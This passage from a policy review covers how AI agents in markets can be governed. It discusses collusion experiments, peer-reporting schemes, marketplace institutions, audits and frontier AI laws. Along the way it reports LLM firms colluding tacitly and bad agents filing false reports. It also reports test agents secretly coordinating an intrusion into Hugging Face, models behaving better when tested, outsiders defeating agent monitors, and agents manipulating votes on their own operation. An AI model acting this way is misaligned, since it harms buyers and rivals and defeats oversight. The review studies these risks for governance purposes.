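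They graded each run from 0 to 4 by how far concentration and specialisation exceeded their competitive levels. The table shows the average grade.

| Models running the two firms | No rules | Written ban | Governance graph |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 Mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash | 3.60 | 3.47 | 1.87 |
| Grok-4 Fast | 3.20 | 2.40 | 1.53 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash and Grok-4 Fast | 3.13 | 3.20 | 1.93 |
| GPT-5 Mini | 2.93 | 3.60 | 2.07 |
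| Grok-4 Fast and GPT-5 Mini | 2.93 | 2.73 | 1.60 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 2.80 | 2.73 | 1.93 |
| All runs | 3.10 | 3.02 | 1.82 |

Half the runs without rules reached grade 4, which Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues call severe collusion. The share was 44.4% with the written ban and 5.6% with the governance graph. The graph lowered the average grade for all six pairings, while the ban helped with Grok-4 Fast but made collusion worse with GPT-5 Mini.

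Even with published rules, at least one firm received a sanction in 81 of the 90 governed runs. The Controller issued 303 warnings, 427 fines and 12 suspensions. It rejected another 244 requests for suspension because the signs of coordination had not lasted long enough. This caution was useful because suspending one of two firms gives the other a monopoly.

### A detector that firms could satisfy

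The experiment shows that the whole package works better than a ban, but not which part caused the improvement. Every round, firms received notices with instructions to diversify across products, which is more specific than anything in the ban. No condition included these notices without fines, so the advice may explain some of the improvement.

More seriously, the measurements may miss firms that raise prices without dividing the market. The Oracle and the grades both measure concentration and specialisation. If both firms in Lin and colleagues' market gradually cut their output of both products by 18%, the price would rise to 70, the same as in a fully divided market, and each firm would earn about 1,582 instead of 1,444. But market shares would stay the same as under competition, so the run would get a grade of 0.

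The grades can also be too severe. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues mention that firms in Lin and colleagues' earlier runs often settled at about 80 units of one product and 5 of the other. With 85 units of each product on sale, the price would be 57.50, lower than under competition, yet the run would count as severe collusion. Average profits per run fell under the governance graph from 79,829 to 66,815, but that figure includes the fines. The main comparison does not cover prices or consumer surplus, so it is unclear how much buyers gained.

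Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues accept that a market with two firms, no communication and no new entrants leaves out much of real commerce, and that firms may learn to game fixed thresholds. To prevent such gaming, Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2025), in *Distributional AGI Safety*, would withhold the details of monitoring from agents. But under complete secrecy, a firm cannot avoid conduct that it does not know is forbidden, and outsiders cannot check whether the overseer followed its own rules. A principal could publish the prohibited conduct and the penalties but keep the exact thresholds private at first, then release them later so that others can check past decisions.

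### When agents report one another

The Oracle needs only public data, but many rules concern conduct that someone has to read and judge, such as misleading advertising. A principal can save effort by letting agents report one another. Ye and Steinhardt (2026), in *Norm Enforcement for AI Agents*, tested such reporting in three simulated settings: marketing on social media, competition between chatbot services, and fishing in a shared lake. Half the agents in each simulation were bad. Some came from a model that Ye and Steinhardt had trained on material such as faulty medical advice and insecure code. Others had instructions to win at all costs, and in some versions they also had hints or orders to misuse the reporting system.

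When every report led to immediate removal, bad agents in the marketing and chatbot settings filed many false reports against competitors, even when their training had nothing to do with reporting. Good agents were removed nearly as fast as bad ones. In the fishery, the same model's reports were mostly accurate. A rival that overfished reduced everyone's future catch, so bad agents benefited from reporting honestly.

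Ye and Steinhardt compared five mechanisms for handling reports. Their score reflects how much faster a mechanism removes agents that break the rules than it removes agents that follow them, and random removal scores 1. The table gives each mechanism's worst and best scores across 12 combinations of setting and type of bad agent.

| Mechanism | What follows a report | Worst | Best |
|---|---|---|---|
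| Naive | The agent it names is out | 0.74 | 3.14 |
| Checked | A small language model checks the report before any removal | 0.92 | 5.07 |
| Backfire | As in Checked, but the reporter is out if the check fails | 0.72 | 6.83 |
| RepVote | A check only when reports from reliable agents add up to enough suspicion | 1.25 | 7.65 |
| EscRepVote | As in RepVote, with growing penalties for repeated false reports | 1.77 | 4.47 |

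Backfire worked best against agents told to abuse the system, because they filed so many false reports that they soon eliminated themselves. But it also removed good agents when they made an honest mistake or the checking model made an error. In the chatbot setting with specially trained bad agents, Backfire did worse than chance.

RepVote gives each reporter a reputation of

(2 + v)/(3 + v + f)

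where *v* is the number of its reports that checks have confirmed and *f* the number they have rejected. Each report adds the reporter's reputation to a suspicion score for the accused, and a check follows when that score reaches 2/3. A new agent starts at 2/3, so its first report is enough. The weakness is that an agent can mix true and false reports. With five of each, it still has a reputation of 7/13, or 0.54, and two more reports will trigger another check.

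EscRepVote replaces *f* with k(1 + 2 + … + f), so each false report counts more than the last. If *k* is 3, the same agent's reputation falls to 7/53, or 0.13, and it has to file six reports to trigger a check. An agent with five true reports and one mistake keeps a reputation of 0.64. EscRepVote came first or second in 11 of the 12 combinations, and in 8 of them it needed less checking than the Checked mechanism. A principal that does not know what kind of bad agent to expect should therefore prefer it, even though Backfire's best results are better.

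All five mechanisms may work less well in practice. The bad agents did not try to deceive the checking model directly, for example by hiding instructions in their posts. Removal was also permanent, so an agent removed by mistake could not return.

### Eight arrangements for one marketplace

*Formal Mechanisms for Market Stability in Self-Interested Agent Societies* (Ng and Shen, 2026) compares a wider range of institutions. In its marketplace, 18 agents running on DeepSeek-V3 each make one of three goods. An agent loses 1 for each unit it makes and gains 3 for each unit it consumes of the other two goods, so it has to trade. There is no money, and an agent that accepts a trade can take the other side's goods without delivering its own. Ng and Shen instructed each agent to care only about its own total. After round 50, they added 4 saboteurs that always cheat, followed by another 4 after round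 100 and 8 more after round 150.

| Arrangement | How it works | Rounds 1–50 | Rounds 151–200 | All 200 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mediation | A neutral program completes the trade if both sides ask it to | 359 | 407 | 1,556 |
| Network rewiring | Agents can cut links to cheats and seek new partners | 339 | 336 | 1,352 |
| Governance graph | A program warns, fines and suspends cheats | 318 | 319 | 1,288 |
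| Communication only | Agents can only warn one another | 318 | 283 | 1,209 |
| Contracts | A signatory that fails to deliver pays the other 6 | 271 | 287 | 1,130 |
| Public reputation | Everyone sees each agent's trading score | 283 | 256 | 1,105 |
| Courts | Victims can pay 1 to file a complaint | 206 | 189 | 852 |
| Costly punishment | Agents can spend 1 to take 3 from another | 189 | 160 | 685 |

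The figures are the average gains of honest agents. These gains were highest under mediation, and its advantage grew when saboteurs joined. Mediation was free, and neither side could cheat once both had handed a trade to the mediator. Agents used it for 57.8% of trades.

Contracts offered similar protection but required more steps. Agents rejected or ignored about 1,450 of the 4,817 contracts that others proposed, and broke 21% of those that came due. Few agents used the courts, which charged a fee of 1 for each complaint, paid successful complainants 3 and fined unsuccessful ones 2. A complaint was therefore worthwhile only for an agent that thought it had more than a 60% chance of winning.

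Ng and Shen say that costly punishment failed because agents left others to punish cheats. That would explain why it did no better than communication alone, but not why its result was 43% lower. The gap was already large in the first 50 rounds, before any saboteurs arrived. The punishments themselves may have lowered the result, since each one destroys a combined 4 units of value for the two agents involved. *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games* (2026) also found that costly punishment slightly reduced cooperation, in a game where players contribute to a shared pot. Models with 1.5 to 14 billion parameters punished generous players more than selfish ones, while a model with 32 billion mostly punished selfish ones.

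Ng and Shen then replaced the simple saboteurs with language models and rewrote the models' instructions six times to find the most damaging attack on mediation. The strongest version lowered honest agents' gains by 13.3%. It cited real trades and added claims about motives that nobody could check, for example that a partner was saving its best offers for someone else. It also wasted honest agents' time with attractive offers that it would cheat on.

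The weakest version appeared to raise honest agents' gains by 14%. Ng and Shen suggest that these saboteurs accidentally gave honest agents more partners to trade with. But they ran each condition only once, so a difference of that size could also be due to chance. The governance graph's 7% lead over communication alone is therefore weak evidence that it helped, and mediation's 15% lead over network rewiring is not much stronger evidence. The poor results for courts and costly punishment are more convincing.

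### Matching the mechanism to the harm

Ng and Shen conclude that preventing misconduct works better than punishing it. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues obtained a large effect from fines, but they studied collusion between firms, which harms buyers, rather than traders cheating each other. A mediator can prevent cheating by making sure that both traders deliver, but it would carry out a collusive bargain as faithfully as an honest one. Peer reports would not help much either, because both firms gain from colluding. The principal itself has to look for collusion or give customers a way to report it.

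The two July studies also seem to conflict on reputation, which helped in Ye and Steinhardt's simulations but did worse than communication alone in Ng and Shen's marketplace. Ye and Steinhardt used reputation scores to determine how seriously to take an agent's accusations, whereas Ng and Shen's traders used them to judge whom to trust. In the marketplace, every agent started with a perfect score of 1, and each new trade counted for only a tenth of the updated score, so a saboteur that cheated in its first five trades would still have a score of 0.59.

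*Designing Institutions for Autonomous AI* (Törnberg, 2026) proposes a better way to settle such questions, which is to give identical populations of agents the same tasks under different rules. Researchers can rarely do this with people, because societies with different institutions also differ in their histories and resources. Törnberg derives seven principles from research on human institutions and treats them as hypotheses to test, because agents may respond to rules in unfamiliar ways. One principle is that anyone who exercises authority should have to record their reasons and face independent appeals. None of these three experiments let a sanctioned agent appeal. Törnberg also warns that agents develop informal conventions that can undermine formal rules, so researchers should measure what a population achieves separately from whether it stays within its limits.

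### Identities that last

An owner can escape a bad reputation, as well as a ban, by returning under a new name. In EscRepVote, an agent whose reputation had fallen to 0.13 could open a new account and start again at 2/3. *Tempting the Agent* (Gatta, Naviglio and Tarantelli, 2026) models the choice between protecting a reputation and exploiting it for gain.

Suppose an agent handles $10,000 of clients' money a month for a 5% fee. It could steal 60% of the money, and a new identity would cost it $500. It earns $500 in an honest month and $5,500 by stealing, after paying for the new identity. The difference equals ten months of fees, so theft pays if the agent can rebuild its business in less than ten months. A better reputation does not solve the problem, because clients then entrust the agent with more money. If the amount doubles, the agent earns $1,000 in an honest month and $11,500 by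 stealing, so theft pays if rebuilding takes less than ten and a half months.

A principal can require a stake, a deposit that the agent forfeits if it cheats. Even if the agent does not care about its future business, stealing brings in no more than an honest month when the stake, as a share of the money it handles, is at least

(θ − f − R/V)/(1 − a)

Here θ is the share the agent could steal, *f* its fee, *R* the cost of a new identity, *V* the money it handles and *a* the monthly cost of tying up each dollar of the stake. The formula leaves out the cost of doing the work well. If *a* is 2%, the stake has to be about 51%, or $5,100. Tying up that sum costs an honest agent $102 a month, a fifth of its fee, so stakes can drive honest agents out of a marketplace.

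A permanent account number does not by itself establish who is accountable for an agent. ERC-8004, a standard that developers proposed in 2025 for agents on the Ethereum blockchain, gives each agent a lasting identifier and a public record of feedback. Gatta and colleagues call this a protocol identity, and distinguish it from an economic identity, which links the agent to someone who can bear the consequences of its actions. Tomašev and colleagues propose admitting an agent to a market only if its identifier leads to an owner with a verified legal identity, and applying the same rule to any agents it creates. Törnberg likewise places accountability with the operator, because an agent's owner can copy, replace or reconfigure it.

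Johnson (2026), in *Deliberative Curation*, points out that an agent without memory between sessions may not know that it received a warning yesterday. The governance graph avoids this problem by repeating each firm's standing in every round's instructions. Johnson's system instead relies on software-enforced limits, such as a cap on how often an agent can contribute, and notifies the operator when sanctions become more severe. It would also quarantine an agent whose errors look random, because the agent is probably broken, and reserve sanctions for agents whose errors follow a pattern. The simulation of this system never triggered the sanctions, so they remain untested.

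### Dividing the blame for a joint harm

Even when a principal can identify each agent, it must work out who did what before it knows whom to penalise. *Visibility into AI Agents* (Chan, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) proposed that agents carry identifiers, that deployers monitor them as they act, and that someone keep logs of their activity. The company running an agent can record all its outputs, while a website the agent visits can record only the requests it receives. The paper also noted that there was no reliable way to tell when one agent had created another, so a record could stop at the point where the first agent passed work to the second.

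Even a complete record may not identify a culprit. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* notes that some group outcomes have no single point of failure. The usual test is whether the harm would have happened if one agent had acted differently. Suppose three agents share a budget of $1,000 and each spends $600. If any one of them had spent nothing, the other two would still have overspent, so no agent is responsible under this test. A common solution is to count how many other agents would have had to act differently before a given agent's choice made the difference. Here that number is one, and the standard measure gives each agent a responsibility of 1/(1 + 1), or one half. These figures need not add up to 1, so a principal that wants to split a fine still has to scale them.

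*Counterfactual Reasoning for Causal Responsibility Attribution in Probabilistic Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) extends this approach to outcomes that depend partly on chance. It also considers what each agent was able to do, and studies how agents would behave if they knew they might be held responsible. *Audita* (Du and Chen, 2026) combines graded responsibility with a tamper-evident record of every command that passes between machines. In the paper's tests, this system cut the error in assigning responsibility to a third of the standard method's, and forged evidence did not change its verdicts.

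A record of commands is less useful against silent collusion, because firms can divide a market without sending each other commands. The governance graph has to infer each firm's part from its output, and the resulting penalties can look uneven. In one run with GPT-5 Mini, firm 2 had paid $3,028 in penalties and faced a fine of 100% of its profits while firm 1 was in good standing. A firm can diversify by itself, but the market for a product that it alone sells stays fully concentrated until its rival starts making the product or the firm gives it up.

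Principals also need to decide whether to blame agents or owners. Törnberg describes how about 1,200 agents in OpenAI's security tests in July 2026 found a way to communicate and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them took part in the intrusion into Hugging Face. To prevent a repeat, OpenAI needs to know which agents started the plan and how it spread. The fact that all the agents belonged to one company matters more for deciding who should compensate Hugging Face. That decision is harder when agents from several owners trigger one another's actions. *Agents of Chaos* (2026) finds that current systems do not make clear whether the owner, the user who triggered an action or the organisation that deployed the agent should be held responsible. In February 2026, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology made agent identity and authorisation priorities for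 new standards.

Some protective measures can work before anyone has determined who is to blame. Tomašev and colleagues propose circuit breakers like those on stock exchanges, which would slow or halt trading when, for example, the number of transactions between agents suddenly jumps. They would also charge agents for the costs they impose on others. An agent would pay a high fee for each near-copy of an existing entry it added to a shared database, but little for adding something new. The marketplace could collect this fee without proving that the agent had broken a rule, but it would need a reliable way to tell useful repetition from clutter.

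## How public regulators oversee the firms behind the agents

A marketplace's rules bind only the agents that trade there. Public regulators can reach more agents, but they mostly have to work through the firms behind them, and those firms know far more about their own systems than the regulators do.

### Licences that only compliant firms want

Singh, Rodemann and colleagues (2026), in *Incentive Aware AI Regulations*, design a scheme for regulating providers that keep their data, weights and training methods secret. The regulator can only observe how the service performs on a limited number of cases, and a bad model may do well on those by luck. The scheme aims to keep out every non-compliant provider without losing any compliant one, which Singh and colleagues call the perfect market outcome.

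The regulator charges an entry fee, *C*, and offers a menu of licences. Under each licence, the test results determine the most the provider may charge for its service, up to a cap of *R*. The provider knows how its service tends to perform, and picks a licence or stays out of the market. The menu works if no non-compliant provider can expect to recover the fee under any licence, and every compliant provider can expect to earn more than the fee under at least one.

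Suppose a service complies if it fails in fewer than 5% of cases. The fee is $1 million. A provider whose service handles 50 test cases without a failure may earn $12.9 million, and any other provider earns nothing.

| Failure rate | Chance of passing | Expected revenue |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 60.5% | $7.8 million |
| 4% | 13.0% | $1.7 million |
| 5% | 7.7% | $0.99 million |
| 10% | 0.5% | $0.07 million |

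Providers with a failure rate of 5% or more expect to lose money, so they stay out without the regulator having to prove anything against them. For a pass-or-fail licence like this one, a non-compliant provider's chance of passing must be no higher than *C*/*R*, the fee divided by the cap. The test therefore has to be stricter when the market is more valuable. If the cap were $1 billion and the fee still $1 million, a non-compliant provider's chance of passing could be at most 0.1%.

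The outcome is perfect only in that the right providers want to enter. A compliant provider with a failure rate of 4% would still lose its fee 87% of the time, which a small firm might not be able to afford. A longer test would reduce this risk.

### Why checklists cause trouble

Singh and colleagues prove that a perfect menu exists only for rules under which every random mixture of non-compliant services is also non-compliant. In mathematical terms, the non-compliant distributions of evidence must form a closed, convex set. A limit on the overall failure rate meets this condition, but a list of separate requirements usually does not.

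For example, suppose a service has to be right in more than 80% of cases for each of two equally large groups of users.

| Service | Accuracy for group A | Accuracy for group B | Complies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model 1 | 70% | 98% | No |
| Model 2 | 98% | 70% | No |
| One of the two, chosen at random for each case | 84% | 84% | Yes |

The expected value of any licence to the mixed service is the average of its values to the two failing models. If that average covers the licence fee, the value to at least one of the failing models must cover it too. No menu of licences can therefore admit the mixed service and exclude both models.

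The regulator can solve this by treating all such mixtures as non-compliant. In the example, it would require an average accuracy above 90%. Any provider that meets this standard is right more than 80% of the time for each group, but the standard also excludes an honest provider with 85% for both. Lowering the required average to 84% would admit that provider, but it would also admit one that scores 72% for group A and 99% for group B. Rules that protect the worst-served group of users generally have this problem.

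Singh and colleagues tested the theory in three small experiments. In the first, a provider mixed three prohibited patterns of results in equal parts. A regulator that compared the mixture with each pattern separately licensed the provider, but one that also considered mixtures of the patterns did not.

The second experiment used two image classifiers that had to tell landbirds from waterbirds. In the training pictures, 95% of the waterbirds appeared against water, so a model could do well by relying on the background. To exclude such models, the regulator set a fee of 15 and a cap of 250. A model trained to do well on the hardest group of pictures reached the cap, but a model with ordinary training never earned back its fee. Most of the difference came from pictures such as waterbirds on land.

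The third experiment limited the gap between two groups' rates of favourable decisions to 0.6. Simulated providers with a gap of up to about 0.45 entered the market, but some compliant providers closer to the limit could not profit because the regulator's measure overstated the gap. In this set-up, a true gap of 0.55 registers as 0.62. The error did not let any unfair providers in.

These experiments show that the licences can separate known good models from known bad ones. They do not test whether firms would respond to such licences as the theory predicts. A model that recognises a test could behave better during it, although Singh and colleagues' method can also use evidence from continuous monitoring of the live service, which would be harder to manipulate. The theory also assumes that one provider's results do not depend on what other providers do, so it does not cover two firms whose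 agents push prices up together.

### What current law requires

Current laws on advanced AI mainly require the largest developers to publish safety plans, follow them and report serious incidents. They do not use licences of this kind.

California passed the first such law in the United States, SB 53, in September 2025. It applies to developers of "frontier models", which it defines as general-purpose models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Most of its duties fall on developers with annual revenue above $500 million, according to the text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025). These developers must publish a framework that covers ten subjects, including how they test for dangerous capabilities and how they manage risks from using their models internally. They must also follow the framework, publish a report with each new model, and send the state regular summaries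 of internal risks. The law lets each developer decide what its safety measures are. According to a California Assembly committee analysis, it also prescribes no particular standards for these disclosures.

New York's RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027 and has similar requirements. Illinois went further with SB 315, the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*. The governor signed it on July 6, 2026, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*, and it takes effect on January 1, 2027. From 2028, large developers must hire an independent auditor every year to check whether they comply. Neither California nor New York requires this, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), but an earlier draft of California's SB 53 would have required yearly audits from 2030, according to a California Assembly committee analysis.

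The EU AI Act sets specific rules for general-purpose models with "systemic risk", a category presumed to include any model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations. Providers must evaluate these models, including by trying to make them misbehave, and reduce the risks they find. They must also report serious incidents and protect the models from theft.

| Law | Takes effect | Deadline for incident reports | Yearly independent audit | Maximum fine |
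|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | January 2026 | 15 days | No | $1 million per violation |
| New York RAISE Act | January 2027 | 72 hours | No | $1 million for a first violation |
| Illinois SB 315 | January 2027; frameworks and audits from 2028 | 72 hours | Yes | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for later ones |
| EU AI Act, models with systemic risk | August 2025; fines from August 2026 | "Without undue delay" | No | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

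The American fines are small for firms of this size. A million dollars is at most 0.2% of a large developer's annual revenue. By Becker's condition for deterrence, a developer that would save $5 million by skipping a promised safety test comes out ahead even if it is certain to be fined. California's drafters originally proposed a maximum of $10 million, but a later California Legislature analysis shows that they cut it to $1 million. The laws therefore rely heavily on publicity and on how customers, investors and courts respond to the information.

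The Illinois law also gives developers a reason to keep their commitments vague. A developer can be fined for breaking its own framework, so each specific promise exposes it to another possible fine. Writing only vague commitments would also make its audit easier to pass.

### Whether these laws cover groups of agents

The three state laws concern "catastrophic risk". California and Illinois define it in the same words, as more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, from "a single incident involving a frontier model". The model must also have helped someone make a weapon of mass destruction, evaded the control of its developer or user, or committed a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight.

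This definition can cover a group if its members are copies of one model. If a thousand agents running on the same model carried out a cyberattack together, the attack would be a single incident involving a frontier model. The definition does not cover harm that builds up from many separate events. Pricing agents that overcharged customers by $1 billion over a year would fall outside it, because there would be no single incident and high prices are not on the list of prohibited conduct. Illinois leaves duties under other laws in place, so competition law could still apply.

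Harm that involves several developers' models is a harder case. Each developer has to consider only risks to which its own model would "materially contribute", and neither law defines that phrase. If agents from ten developers each played a small part in a disaster, every developer could argue that its model's part was immaterial. All three state laws also exclude harm that a model causes in combination with other software, unless the model materially contributed to the harm (Latham & Watkins, *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI*, 2026).

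The duties also fall on the wrong firms for many group failures. A company that builds a team of agents on someone else's model has no duties under these laws, and neither does a marketplace where agents meet. The laws come closest to overseeing groups when they require large developers to manage the risks of using their own models internally, including the risk that a model gets around its overseers. But a developer would not automatically have to report an intrusion like the one OpenAI's agents carried out against Hugging Face. If nobody was hurt and the damage was below $1 billion, the intrusion would count as a "critical safety incident" only if the model had deceived its developer to escape its controls or monitoring, in a way that showed a materially higher catastrophic risk.

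The EU's definition of systemic risk is broader. It includes serious effects on public health, safety, fundamental rights or society as a whole that can spread through the many products built on a model, and it sets no minimum number of deaths. But the risk must still come from the capabilities of a general-purpose model, and each provider assesses its own models. The Act's separate rules for high-risk uses, such as hiring, also place duties on firms that deploy AI systems, but they apply to one system at a time. None of the four laws makes anyone responsible for testing how different firms' agents behave together.

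### Who chooses and pays the auditor

Under the Illinois law, the developer chooses and pays the auditor. Neither may have a financial interest in the other, and the payment may not depend on the result. The auditor must have experience working with experts in the safety of frontier models. Its report must describe the developer's internal controls and any important departures from the law's requirements, and the lead auditor must sign it.

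Under these rules, the developer can still hire a different auditor the following year. Suppose an auditor charges $2 million a year and expects to keep a client for five more years if the client is satisfied. A critical report then puts $10 million in future fees at risk, even though this year's fee is safe. The law also leaves unclear whether an auditor may sell consulting services to the same developer, and it creates no body to accredit or inspect auditors. A columnist in The Korea Times (2026) praised Illinois for requiring the audits but pointed out that the law leaves open who will perform them.

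Auditors in other industries have faced the same conflict. *Outsider Oversight* (Raji, Xu and colleagues, 2022) surveys audits in fields such as finance, health and environmental protection. It concludes that audits alone are unlikely to make AI developers accountable, and that much depends on the institutions around the audits. Before the energy company Enron collapsed in 2001, for example, its auditor, Arthur Andersen, earned more from advising the company than from auditing it. Congress responded by barring auditors from selling most consulting services to the listed companies they audit, and by creating a public board to inspect audit firms.

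The best experimental evidence comes from pollution audits in Gujarat, India. In *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors*, Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) found that auditors whom factories chose and paid often reported emissions just below the legal limit when the true figure was higher. For a randomly selected group of factories, the experimenters assigned auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central fund and remeasured some of the emissions to check their reports. These auditors reported more truthfully, and the factories then polluted less.

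Illinois has adopted none of these three measures, but it could add them without much new administrative structure. Its emergency management agency already collects a share of the law's administrative costs from each large developer. It could also collect the audit fees, assign auditors at random and have a second auditor repeat part of the work. Random assignment would be less useful if only a few firms had the necessary expertise. Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) compares the Illinois audits with those the EU requires of large online platforms under its Digital Services Act, so some of the expertise may come from those EU audits.

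The EU AI Act lets the regulator choose who evaluates a model. If a provider's information is insufficient, the European Commission can evaluate a general-purpose model itself or appoint independent experts to do so, and it can demand access to the model and its source code. This keeps evaluators from depending on the firms they evaluate, but evaluations happen only when the Commission decides to start one.

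### What outsiders can see and publish

Even an honest auditor needs access to the evidence. Illinois gives auditors access to everything they reasonably need, including unredacted versions of the developer's public documents. The developer may require them to work on its premises and may restrict copying and note-taking. The developer then publishes the audit report, with whatever redactions it considers necessary to protect trade secrets, security or public safety. The state can request a copy of the report, but the law allows the developer to redact that copy too.

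The *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, by the research organisation METR, shows how such an arrangement can work. METR wanted to know how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's AI research, since a sharp acceleration could produce dangerous capabilities with little warning. Anthropic invited METR to review its internal data over about 11 weeks. According to NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*, METR relies on donations and takes no payment for its assessments, although AI companies give it free access to their models.

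METR's staff interviewed Anthropic's researchers and saw test scores for unreleased models, data on computing power and training, and forecasts for future models. They estimated that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, and that AI probably accounted for most of the acceleration. The estimate had a wide uncertainty range, roughly 1.3 to 3 times, as the newsletter thezvi notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*.

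Outsiders could not have made this estimate from public information, and they cannot check it. Anthropic had the right to redact anything that was not already public, and it removed much of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR had the right to disclose that evidence had been redacted and whether its findings depended on it. In a summary that uncutnews.ch republished in German, METR says that much of the redacted evidence was open to several interpretations, and that the public has to rely on METR's judgement far more than is ideal.

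Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. In a statement quoted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he defended them because the details were commercially sensitive and because they could show other developers how to go faster, which would increase the risk METR was worried about. The second reason is serious, but it does not justify hiding the evidence from everyone outside the company. A regulator or a second team of assessors could read the full report in confidence and say publicly whether the evidence supports its conclusions.

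METR has the right to describe the redactions itself, which is a better safeguard than the one in Illinois, where the developer explains what it removed. METR has also been willing to criticise companies that give it access. In May 2026, it found that a section of an Anthropic risk report did not adequately support its conclusion, partly because the section relied on a small, poorly framed staff survey. But METR works by invitation, and a company that dislikes its findings can decline to invite it again. The main advantage of the Illinois law over voluntary assessments is that it removes this option by requiring companies to admit auditors.

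METR's *Updates* describe two exercises in which outsiders spent three weeks trying to defeat the systems that Anthropic and OpenAI use to monitor their own agents. In both, the outsiders found new weaknesses. A regulator that cannot monitor a firm's agents itself could require tests like these to learn how well the firm can.

### When principals disagree

Someone has to choose the goal that a licence, law or audit enforces. Singh and colleagues start from a requirement the regulator has already set. Lawmakers in California, New York and Illinois chose to focus on catastrophes, while those in the EU also included fundamental rights. People who care most about jobs, prices or bias would have chosen other goals.

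Economists call it "common agency" when several principals try to steer the same agent. Their incentives can cancel out. If a city pays an energy company $10 for each unit of power it saves, and a supplier pays the same company $10 for each extra unit it sells, the company has no reason to change anything, and it gets paid by one of them whatever it does. The principals would do better to agree on a goal first, but voting may not produce one.

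Suppose a city wants an AI agent to manage its electricity grid and must decide what the agent should prioritize. Three groups of equal size rank the options differently.

| Group | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Households | Cheap power | Reliable power | Clean power |
| Hospital staff | Reliable power | Clean power | Cheap power |
| Environmentalists | Clean power | Cheap power | Reliable power |

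Two of the three groups prefer cheap power to reliable power, two prefer reliable power to clean power, and two prefer clean power to cheap power. If the city votes first on cheap or reliable power and then sets the winner against clean power, clean power wins. If it starts with reliable or clean power, cheap power wins. Whoever decides the order of the votes can therefore decide the result. Difficulties like this led Korinek and Balwit to define social alignment only by the rankings on which people generally agree.

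### Giving affected people control of the computing budget

*Resourced Authority* (Chandra, Gujar and Ghalme, 2026) proposes a way for the people an agent affects to decide whether it may keep running. The method controls the agent through its supply of computing power, and these people make a new decision at the end of each period.

Before a period starts, safety experts certify the most computing power the agent could safely use. The firm deploying the agent sets the rules for the vote and deposits a bond. Each affected person, whose identity someone has verified, can then contribute a special currency either in support of the agent or against it. At the deadline, a program calculates a score for each side:

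score = (√x₁ + √x₂ + … + √xₙ)²

Here x₁ to xₙ are the individual contributions. The square roots give more weight to the number of contributors than to the size of their contributions. In the paper's example, five supporters contribute 4 each and one objector contributes 36. The supporters contribute only 20 in total, but they score (5 × 2)² = 100, while the objector scores 36.

The agent may start if the supporters' score reaches a minimum and exceeds the objectors' score by a set margin. It needs a smaller margin to continue, so that small changes in opinion do not keep switching it on and off. For example, if the margin is 50 to start and 20 to continue, a lead of 64 is enough for the agent to start. It keeps running if the lead falls to 30 in the next period, and stops if the lead falls below 20.

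If the agent wins approval, it receives a digitally signed licence for a set amount of computing power. A larger lead increases that amount, up to the certified limit. The chips running the agent check the licence and stop when it is used up or expires, so nobody has to order the firm to switch the agent off. The necessary hardware exists only as prototypes.

After the period, the hardware confirms which model ran and how much power it used. It cannot determine whether the agent did any harm, so an auditor or a court-like process decides that, and people can challenge the finding. If the finding is harm, the firm loses its bond to the objectors who were harmed. If the agent never ran, contributors get their currency back, with a bonus for those who committed early.

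#### Problems with the vote

The scoring rule prevents one rich objector from outvoting a community, but it can also let a community override someone who would suffer badly. Suppose 21 people would each gain 1 from an agent and one person would lose 400. If everyone contributes as much as they stand to gain or lose, the supporters score 441 and the objector 400. If supporters must lead by 40, the agent would start, although it would do about 19 times as much harm as good. Chandra and colleagues acknowledge that willingness to contribute is not the same as welfare.

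Objecting is also risky. If the agent runs, the objectors' contributions are spent along with everyone else's. Only people who contributed against the agent can share in the bond, so a person who is harmed but could not afford to object, or did not expect to need to, gets none of it.

The rule depends completely on verified identities. If the objector in the paper's example split the contribution of 36 among nine false accounts, the score would rise from 36 to 324. Chandra and colleagues assume that another system prevents this.

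They regard manipulation by the agent as the central unsolved problem. An agent can persuade the people who vote on it, fake popular support, or behave especially well before a vote. Paying out the bond based on verified harm instead of public opinion limits what the agent gains from manipulation but does not stop it from winning the vote. Their proof of the vote's outcome also assumes that everyone knows how much the agent matters to everyone else, and they have not tested the mechanism on people.

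#### Who might adopt it

A firm has little reason to let outsiders switch off its product, so Chandra and colleagues suggest three ways the mechanism could be adopted. A regulator could require it for certain high-impact agents, much as clinical trials need an independent board to monitor patients' safety. A cooperative, a city or a group of scientists could choose it for an agent they own together, because the people who vote are also the customers. Or an AI developer could use a reduced version internally, without a public vote, as a checkpoint for risky agents.

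The proposal limits a firm's liability to its bond as long as the agent stays within its licence, to make the first two routes attractive to firms. This could weaken the firm's incentive to prevent harm that exceeds the bond. If the bond is $1 million and the agent could cause $50 million of damage, the firm has no financial reason to worry about the other $49 million. To avoid this, the bond would have to be close to the worst plausible harm, which many firms could not afford to set aside.

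The mechanism suits an agent that affects a definable community, does no irreversible harm, needs computing power in proportion to its impact, and produces results that outsiders can verify. Chandra and colleagues think it would suit an agent managing a city's electricity grid. Content moderation fits less well, because people disagree about whether removing a post did harm. The mechanism does not suit a general-purpose chatbot, which has no clear community, or a personal assistant, which serves one person. Competing trading agents have no legitimate group of voters, and a vote is the wrong safeguard for weapons and other irreversible uses.

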